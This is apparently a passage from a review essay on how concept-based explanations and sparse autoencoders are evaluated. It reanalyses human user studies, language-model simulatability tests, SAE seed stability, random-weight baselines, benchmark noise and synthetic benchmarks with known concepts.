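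### Predicting the network and noticing a bias

Studies from 2022 used tasks with right and wrong answers. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues asked nearly 1,000 people to judge a network's predictions using heatmaps or prototype images. The explanations increased trust even in wrong predictions and did not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped 1,150 people predict a network's outputs. The benefit varied widely across three settings, one of which involved a biased network.

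Those two studies did not test lists of named concepts or sets of concept images. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues tested concept-based explanations by asking 240 people which attributes of artificial images a classifier relied on. People who only compared images with the classifier's predictions did better than those given concept-based explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for concepts over example photographs.

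Results for correcting a model are more encouraging. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou in which the concepts that occurred together changed after training. Participants chose which concepts to remove from the model, and their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than fine-tuning or an automatic selection. This task may be easier than the one Sixt and colleagues set, because a person who knows what a class looks like can often tell which concepts shouldn't matter without working out what the network has learned.

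In another study that Furby and colleagues review, users of a document recommendation system edited the concepts in their own profiles, which improved the recommendations by 20–47%. People know their own interests best, so their corrections are usually right. The result may not carry over to tasks where corrections are less reliable, such as a doctor correcting a concept in a photograph of someone's skin.

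### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Furby and colleagues ran two studies of people making decisions with a concept bottleneck model. In one, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed its diagnosis and its scores for clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Its diagnosis was right for seven of the ten photographs. Participants could move a slider to change a concept's score and see whether the diagnosis changed. They were split into two groups, one of which also saw saliency maps.

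Participants made the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time. The group with saliency maps was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the group without them (p = 0.09). The seven people who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not (p = 0.46). Everyone saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts improved diagnosis.

The other study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of Blackjack each. In all but the first game, a model looked at the cards and recommended a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. There were eight groups of about 13 people, which differed in what they saw and in whether their model was accurate or deliberately made worse. The table shows how often players chose the move that a standard strategy guide recommends:

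| What players saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| With sliders: not used, used | 86.6%, 83.8% | 75.7%, 84.3% |
| With sliders and saliency maps: not used, used | 83.4%, 83.4% | 83.5%, 86.6% |

Showing the concepts raised accuracy by about five points on average across the two models (p = 0.042). This is the most direct evidence here that concept explanations can improve decisions, but it is weak. Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only if it goes in one chosen direction. Five results across the two studies have p-values below 0.05, but none would in a two-tailed test, which doubles the p-value. Researchers also have to choose the direction before they see the data. Furby and colleagues tested for lower agreement with the model when people used the sliders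 in the dermatology study, but for higher agreement in the Blackjack study.

Using the sliders made no significant difference to accuracy in Blackjack (p = 0.27). The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 83.3% for players who used them and 84.7% for those who did not. These figures are probably swapped, because the four groups of slider users all averaged between 83.4% and 86.6%, so their overall average can't be 83.3%.

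Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders chose to use them. Careful players might both use the sliders more and play better, so a higher score among slider users might not be due to the sliders. Comparing everyone who had sliders with everyone who did not is safer. With the accurate model, the groups with sliders averaged 83–87%, including players who didn't use them, while the group that saw only the move and the concepts averaged 91%. With the inaccurate model, some of the groups with sliders did better than that group and one did worse.

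When players used the sliders, their move matched a recommendation from the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% when they didn't (p = 0.041). Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Since accuracy improved only with the inaccurate model, they conclude that sliders can lead people to trust a model too much.

However, the 86.7% counts a match with either the original recommendation or any later one, so using the sliders gave players more chances to agree. They agreed with the original recommendation 76.7% of the time, about as often as on other moves, and with the final one 83.3% of the time. The difference between these two rates is only four moves out of the roughly 60 that involved sliders. Players could also have moved the sliders until the model recommended what they already wanted to do, which would increase agreement without increasing trust.

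In the dermatology study, participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the photographs for which they used the sliders, and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped people adjust their trust to the model's actual accuracy, which was 70%. But the model made its original diagnosis before anyone moved a slider, so a more likely explanation is that participants used the sliders when they already disagreed with that diagnosis.

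The 81.8% agreement could still reflect over-trust. If participants were right 78% of the time and their errors were independent of the model's, they would agree with it only about 61% of the time. Participants may have followed the model, or the same photographs may have been difficult for both. Asking participants for a diagnosis before showing them the model's would help distinguish these possibilities.

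The paper reports the inaccurate Blackjack model's accuracy as 81.3% in the description of the experiment but 96.4% in the results section. The second figure is probably a mistake, because it matches the model's accuracy on concepts. Players agreed with this model on about 75% of moves, which is less often than it was right, but they may still have trusted it too much on the moves it got wrong.

The final questionnaire shows why opinions are a poor substitute for performance. Players rated the explanations on ten questions, and Furby and colleagues combined the ratings into a score out of 1. Players who saw only the accurate model's recommendations gave its explanations 0.74, the same score as some groups that had seen concepts. The highest score was 0.78, for the accurate model with concepts but no sliders.

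### Why simulated corrections look better

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on bottleneck models without asking people to make them. They replaced wrong concept predictions with the true labels, and the model's accuracy rose. In studies by Furby and colleagues, participants changed the concepts themselves. Their changes usually made the concept scores more accurate, but the accuracy of the model's final predictions mostly stayed the same or fell. Only the inaccurate Blackjack model tended to benefit.

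A simulation that corrects concepts using true labels makes no mistakes, but people do. Suppose a model predicts ten concepts and gets two wrong. The simulation corrects both. A person who notices 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct predictions would fix 1.2 concepts and spoil 0.4 on average, for a net gain of 0.8. On CUB, the "true" labels can include features hidden in the photograph, which nobody could correct by looking at it.

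A simulation can also correct every concept in every image, but in the two human studies, five of the 12 dermatology participants and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players with sliders never changed any. The others changed two or three concepts at a time on average. Only 14 of the 93 changes in dermatology and 29 of the 243 in Blackjack altered the model's final answer. People may have corrected concepts that mattered to them but had little effect on the model's answer.

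The human results probably also understate what people could achieve, because participants often used the sliders to explore. Furby and colleagues count a change as an error correction if the participant changed the concept only once and set it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, about half of the changes in dermatology and a third of those in Blackjack were corrections. The model's accuracy after exploratory changes is a poor measure of how well people can correct it. To measure this better, researchers could ask participants to correct every concept they believe is wrong, then compare the resulting predictions with those from simulated corrections on the same images.

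### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers give explanations to a language model instead of people. In *ConSim*, the language model predicts the answers of a text classifier, such as one that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. The language model first receives a description of the task, which in some versions includes the most important concepts for each class. It may also receive examples of the classifier's answers, with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, which come without explanations. The score is the share it predicts correctly.

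Explanations did not measurably change GPT-4o-mini's scores when the classes had their real names, presumably because the model could recognise a surgeon's biography without learning anything about the classifier. Explanations clearly helped when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names. GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models ranked the explanation methods similarly.

*ConSim* did not compare these rankings with human ones. It cites earlier evidence that language models' results tend to correlate with people's, but acknowledges there is no proof that people would rank these methods the same way. Agreement among language models is not proof either, because they may all take the same shortcut.

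Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked for such shortcuts. They used equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified texts, so a reader who always predicted the true class would score 50%. But language models given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, which requires predicting the classifier's wrong answer on at least 40% of its errors. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a reader learned anything about the classifier from an explanation.

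Explanations of very different quality could also score the same. To explain the class "dentist", one method gave words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the classes dentist, physician and surgeon. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with easily confused classes, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models could rely less on their own knowledge.

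Hiding the class names creates another problem, because an explanation can reveal them. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that used the class names as concepts, so that the concept for "Class_0" might be "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat all the real concept methods when the classes were anonymous. They recommend including this baseline in any test with hidden names. They also recommend using several language models and choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

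The experiments used non-reasoning language models with up to 15 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve more of the tasks without them.

Hidden names can cause the same problem with human readers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced scene names with letters, but a list that gives "bed" a weight of +4.2 makes it easy to guess which letter stands for "bedroom". A participant could then choose that letter for any bedroom photograph and ignore the other weights.

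## Concepts found without labels, and the random baselines they must beat

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept labels, but it still learns from a particular set of texts or images and may miss concepts that the network has. A person or a language model also still has to name what it finds. The three factors that Ramaswamy and colleagues identified therefore affect SAEs too, in different forms.

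### From activations to named features

An SAE processes one activation vector at a time, such as the 2,304 numbers that the language model Gemma-2-2B computes for a word at one layer.

1. The encoder turns the vector into a score for each of many features, say 73,728 of them.
2. A sparsity step sets nearly all of these scores to zero and leaves perhaps 160.
3. The decoder, which has one direction for each feature, multiplies the directions of the active features by their scores and adds them up to reconstruct the original vector.
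4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction more accurate.

In symbols, with $x$ for the activation vector, $z$ for the feature scores and $\sigma$ for the sparsity step,

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal L$ is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large scores. Some versions enforce sparsity directly. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores for each input, BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

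Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name them, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) collected up to 15 texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what the texts had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used only the description to judge which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. Half of them did, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The share of correct judgements is the feature's interpretability score.

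This score depends on the comparison texts. Suppose a feature responds only to deadlines in contracts, but its name is "legal text". The judge correctly accepts all 50 activating texts. If only one of the 50 random texts is about law, the judge makes one mistake and the name scores 99%, although it is far too broad. Using contracts without deadlines as comparison texts would reveal the problem. The source of the activating texts matters too, since the BERT study found that the texts that activate a neuron can suggest different themes in different corpora.

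### Random seeds and training data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn different features depending on the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

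Some of the unshared features had convincing names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The closest counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague description that scored 0.56. A researcher using the other seed would probably have missed the Supreme Court feature and could have wrongly concluded that the model had no such concept.

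Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed, and found that a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the studies used different language models and numbers of features, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

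Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing random sets of stable ones, even though the unstable sets were four times as large. Stable features were active on 0.44% of words and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger sets were also active more often in total. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

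Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in similar subspaces, so two runs may describe the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. This evidence is weaker than the removal test, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large. A shared subspace also doesn't help someone who wants to name or edit an individual feature.

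The source and amount of training data also affect which features an SAE learns. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on text generated by the language model itself because, as Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, external text can be partly out of distribution for the model. This made features more stable across seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs do not always need large amounts of data to do well on reconstruction and other standard measures, but that their features become more reproducible with more data. A researcher who stops training once the scores level off may therefore get features that another run would not find.

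### What an autoencoder can miss

An SAE may fail to recover a concept that the network represents, partly because its loss rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not each feature corresponds to one concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with data on a circle. An SAE with 4, 8 or 24 features divides the circle into arcs and assigns a feature to each. Adding features makes reconstruction more accurate, so a large SAE may use many features for one common, continuous property and leave few for rare concepts.

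Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the true features of synthetic data, where those features are known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, on these vectors and checked whether the learned features matched the original directions.

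When all 3,200 true features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a success. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which uses nested groups of features, also recovered almost none. Yet these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic test, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

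The uneven frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much from so few features. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. In the test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The missing features therefore have little effect on average reconstruction, but an auditor may be looking for a rare feature.

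Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their synthetic data has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, about three times the density in their Gemma experiments, where the SAEs typically used 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. So it is unclear how well the 7–9% applies to real models. Still, TopK's near-perfect result in the first test shows that the problem the other types failed on was solvable.

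An SAE feature can stop activating when someone rewords the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active after a paraphrase. For rare features, the average rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of active features allowed per input rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. The total number of features in the SAE had little effect on this rate.

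When more features are active, the scores just above and below the cutoff are closer together, so a slight change in wording can push a feature out of the active set. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues point out that some rare features may represent wording rather than meaning, in which case they should disappear after a paraphrase.

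### Baselines with random parts

If standard tests show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, an SAE with random parts should do much worse on them. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
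- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, so training can only adjust the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared the SAEs on four measures. Two were the variance explained and the interpretability score. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, say, while it still associates Paris with the French language. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

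| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90, though the main text gives 0.88), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, the interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and no single baseline comes that close on all three.

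The editing score also gives about 0.5 to an edit that changes nothing, because it averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. At the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so a baseline could roughly match a trained SAE there without changing any facts.

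"Match" is also too strong because, with three seeds per condition, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The other 19 comparisons may include real differences that three seeds were too few to detect. Trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ to a new direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within 0.8 of any starting point is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out close alignment, but each direction can still learn a good deal about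 a feature. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a new direction, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so both scores stayed fairly high with very little movement in the decoder.

The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and therefore the feature's name. The soft-frozen baseline has a normally trained encoder, so its high interpretability score may partly reflect real learning. The frozen-encoder baseline is a stricter test of feature names, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

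The baselines show that a good score is weak evidence of meaningful features. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing picks the best one. But a low-quality SAE with a good score doesn't show that a trained SAE's features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the difference on each measure.

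### Which benchmarks hold up

Measures can also be too noisy to tell good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the usual collection of tests. He ran each measure on the same SAE with five random seeds, checked whether it tracked quality on synthetic data with known features, and recorded how it changed during SAE training.

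Besides sparse probing, interpretability and editing, the six measures included two based on removing features. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men, and tests whether removing the SAE's gender features reduces the bias. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing the features for one class, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. The sixth measure, sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

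| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with recovery of true features | Separates similar SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.004 | Not tested separately | Weakly |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | No |
| Interpretability | 0.016 | Not testable | No |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | Not testable | Weakly |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.031 | 0.65 | No |
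| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.083 | −0.03 with 10 removed | No |

The second column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely, at the 95% level, to be noise from the measure itself. It is about 3.9 times the standard deviation across the five repeats. By this standard, one run of sparse probing could not distinguish the frozen decoder's 0.69 from the trained SAE's 0.72. The interpretability gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is slightly above the threshold, so it may be small but real.

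SCR and TPP did worst. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the synthetic data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR with 10 features than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features, SCR's correlation with recovery of the true features was −0.64. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

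Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six, partly because it uses more datasets, so dataset choice matters here too. But it did not reliably separate similar SAEs. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka type with three seeds each, and on several measures, including one-feature sparse probing, the best variant was different for each seed. A paper that trains each such variant only once may therefore be reporting the effect of the seed.

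A highly repeatable measure can still reward the wrong thing. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing measures against known features, because the synthetic data contains no language and there is no model to edit. The soft-frozen decoder came closest to a trained SAE on these same two measures.

### Matching features to edited photographs

Human labels can provide a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 image vectors, using photographs from CUB and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each labelled concept, they looked for a combination of up to three features that was active on the images showing that concept. The matching score is the F1 of this combination, averaged over concepts.

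A good match can be a coincidence or come from something that accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one concept. They changed a bird's belly from solid to striped, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. Their second score, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond:

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

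The first $\Delta$ is for the added concept and the second is for the removed one. Each is the share of pairs in which the concept's matched features switch on minus the share in which they switch off. Suppose the "striped" features switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, while the "solid" features switch on in 5% and off in 30%. The score is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

Both scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures were worse at telling these conditions apart. One based on the similarity of the images that activate a feature barely changed, and one that predicts labels from features separated the conditions only on COCO. The third, a measure of whether the SAE preserves which images are close to each other, was higher for the untrained SAE, as expected given that random projections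 often preserve distances well.

These results are encouraging for SAEs, but an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than the ones Korznikov and colleagues built. Klotz and colleagues did not test an SAE with a trained encoder and nearly random decoder directions. Such an SAE might do well on both of their scores, because the scores depend only on which features are active.

Larger SAEs also produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, TopK's matching score on CUB still rose until the SAE had 2,048 features, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Choosing the SAE by its matching score would therefore have favoured features that responded poorly to the edits. All the SAEs had much lower matching scores than linear probes trained on the labels, so the image vectors contained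 information that the SAE features did not isolate.

Both scores need labels, so they depend on the choice of dataset. As with Network Dissection, a feature can't be matched to a concept that nobody labelled. The noise in CUB's labels can also cause wrong matches, in which case TAPAScore tests the wrong features. For most of the SAEs, Klotz and colleagues even set the number of active features to 32 because that is the average number of attributes per CUB image.

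In CUB, a feature that recognises a species can match several of that species' typical attributes. The edited images reduce this problem because such a feature should stay the same when only the belly pattern changes. However, in a blind check of 150 bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers still rejected 10.7%.

### How the surrogate changes a faithfulness score

To measure how faithfully a set of discovered concepts reflects a network, researchers need a surrogate, a function that estimates the network's output from the concepts. The choice of surrogate can change the measured faithfulness. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* compared three surrogates on a ResNet50 that sorts images into 101 classes. The first used a small neural network that learns to rebuild the activations from the concepts, and the second rebuilt them with a fixed formula.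 Both then passed the rebuilt activations through the original network's last layer. The third, SURF, multiplies each concept score by its stated importance and adds up the products.

The paper tested them on a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's own last layer, and on two partly or fully random ones. The table shows how often each surrogate reproduced the network's top class:

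| Explanation | Learned network | Fixed reconstruction | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Right concepts, random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

With the learned network, random concepts looked far more faithful (97.6%) than the perfect explanation (9.0%). The 9.0% probably reflects a training failure. The perfect explanation supplies each class's score up to a constant factor, and with 101 classes in a space of 2,048 dimensions, a surrogate of this kind that passes the scores on correctly almost certainly exists. The 97.6% is also hard to interpret, because each random concept provides only one arbitrary number for its class. The surrogate using random concepts usually matched the top class, but its class scores on the same test were off by 168 on average, compared with 2 for the perfect explanation.

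The fixed reconstruction does not use the concept importances, so it gave the same result whether they were correct or random. Readers do use them, so this surrogate would fail to detect an explanation that ranked its concepts wrongly. SURF's top-class figure also barely changed, but its error in the class probabilities rose from 0 with correct importances to 0.862 with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

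SURF's perfect result on the first test was guaranteed, because *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* built the perfect explanation from a linear layer and SURF is the same linear formula. The test shows that SURF can detect random concepts and importances, but not that a linear formula is the right standard for every explanation.

With SURF, the paper compared seven methods that find their own concepts. On the ResNet50, an SAE, HU-MCD, MCD and ICE, which breaks activations down into parts, all matched the network's top class on about 99% of images. Their probability errors differed much more, at 0.195, 0.384, 0.426 and 0.628 respectively. The SAE was the best of the seven, but its error of 0.195 means that its surrogate assigned about a fifth of the total probability to the wrong classes on average. On another network, VGG11, whether the SAE or ICE did better depended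 on the measure. The SAE had a slightly smaller probability error but matched the top class on only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

The comparison is also harder for some methods than for others. ICE and several others find the concepts for each class using only images of that class, but SURF applies them to every image. An explanation of "umbrella" may work well on photographs of umbrellas but produce an umbrella score with a large error on photographs of pianos. SURF works only at a network's last layer, where the remaining step is linear. The SAEs in the language-model studies explain earlier layers, so SURF can't measure how faithful they are.

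## How to design a study that separates these effects

With real photographs, a poor result can come from the method, missing concepts, wrong labels or the person reading the explanation, and researchers rarely know enough about the data to tell which. They know much more when they generate the data from a rule they chose. Elements did this for concept vectors, and two newer benchmarks do it for concept bottleneck models.

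### Robots with a known rule

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated small pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. Eight body parts determine a robot's score $s$, and each counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not:

$$\begin{aligned}s={}&6\,(\text{closed mouth}+\text{round body}+\text{round head}+\text{antennae}+\text{triangular ears})\\&+8\,(\text{pointy feet})-3\,(\text{knees})-2\,(\text{elbows})-16.5 .\end{aligned}$$

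The robot is a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2\,s)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Someone who knew all eight parts could name the right type 99% of the time.

Researchers can change which concepts the model learns, how visible they are and who corrects them, while keeping everything else the same. One study of robot pictures compared two concept lists. The first includes seven of the eight robot parts and leaves out elbows. The second imitates annotators who have seen only some of the robots. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures include only six of them. The annotators list each of these six shapes as a separate concept and never learn that what matters is whether feet are pointy.

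| Model | Before correction | After correction with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 88% | – |
| Bottleneck, right concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Bottleneck, concepts from the incomplete sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |

Correction lifts the bottleneck model above the ordinary network when the model uses the right concepts, but leaves it about two points below with the other list. It falls short because 40% of the test robots have a foot shape that the training pictures lacked. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so correcting them gives the model no information about whether the feet are pointy. After correction, the model is right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

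Because the rule is known, researchers can calculate the best possible accuracy for each list. Without foot shape or elbows, no model could classify more than about 77% of robots correctly, so the model had already reached its limit on robots with unfamiliar feet. Over all test robots, the limit is about 87% for the incomplete list and 93% for the list that lacks only elbows. More training or correction could not have brought a model that uses only the incomplete list up to the ordinary network's 88%. On real data, researchers would have seen only the two-point gap and might have blamed the architecture.

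Three other bottleneck models, which let information from the image bypass the concepts, did not beat the ordinary network with this list either. For one of them, the concept embedding model, a probe trained on the concept vectors of unfamiliar feet classified them as pointy or not with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar feet were only 30–90% accurate. The vectors contained the information in a form that a model trained on familiar feet could not reliably use.

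### Two correctors with the same accuracy

Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced the true labels with answers from two less reliable sources. One was a simulated expert that was right 80% of the time on every concept. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that looked at a larger version of the picture and was right about 80% of the time overall. The expert's answers recovered 42% of the gain from true labels, and the language model's recovered 11%.

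The difference came from knees. The bottleneck's own detector can't see them at this resolution, so knees need correcting more often than any other concept. The language model was right about knees only half the time. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the two sources' answers on knees and left all other answers alone. These are the results for the list of right concepts, where accuracy was 84.5% before correction:

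| Source of the answers | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A study of corrections therefore needs to report accuracy for each concept, since an average can hide an error in the one concept that matters.

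The expert also did worse when correcting more concepts. Someone who is right 80% of the time helps with knees but makes results worse on concepts that the model already detects more reliably than that. Real experts will find some concepts harder than others, so the 42% is not an estimate of what a person would achieve.

Another control from the paper would also work on real data. It replaces the model's score for a concept with the same score rounded to yes or no. The model's answer about the concept stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information that the unrounded score carried beyond the concept. When CLIP had supplied the concept labels, rounding lowered the bottleneck's accuracy by 11.3 points on the robots it was applied to, and correction with true labels lowered it by 14.7. Most of the loss from correction therefore came from removing leaked information.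 With the right concepts and human-style labels, rounding did not lower accuracy, and correction with true labels raised it by 25.4 points.

Results were similar on real photographs of 25 bird species from CUB. Correction raised the accuracy of a bottleneck whose labels were recorded separately for each image from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered the accuracy of one whose labels came from CLIP from 84.8% to 44.5%. This was a single training run, but the reversal is so large that measuring accuracy only before correction would lead anyone who plans to make corrections to choose the wrong model.

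### Small errors on a Sudoku board

In the second benchmark, a model checks completed Sudoku boards. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The model answers by itself only when its confidence exceeds a threshold meant to ensure 99% accuracy. Otherwise, it passes the board to a person.

Skirzyński and colleagues showed the same boards at 50 and 10 pixels per cell. The lower resolution reduced the bottleneck's concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and the share that the model could handle without help fell from 80% to 59%. If errors on the 27 concepts were independent, about 50% and 89% of boards would have contained one. The actual shares were lower because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once, so errors cluster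 on the same boards. When a decision depends on many concepts, a paper should report how often all of them are right, as well as the average accuracy per concept.

An ordinary network handled only 3% of boards at the higher resolution. Concepts may not account for the whole difference between it and the bottleneck model, because the bottleneck model's architecture also groups the cells by row, column and block. The ordinary network had to learn these groups from 600 training boards. Giving it the same grouping without the concept labels would separate the two advantages. This confound does not affect the measured effect of resolution, which comes from comparing the same architecture at different resolutions.

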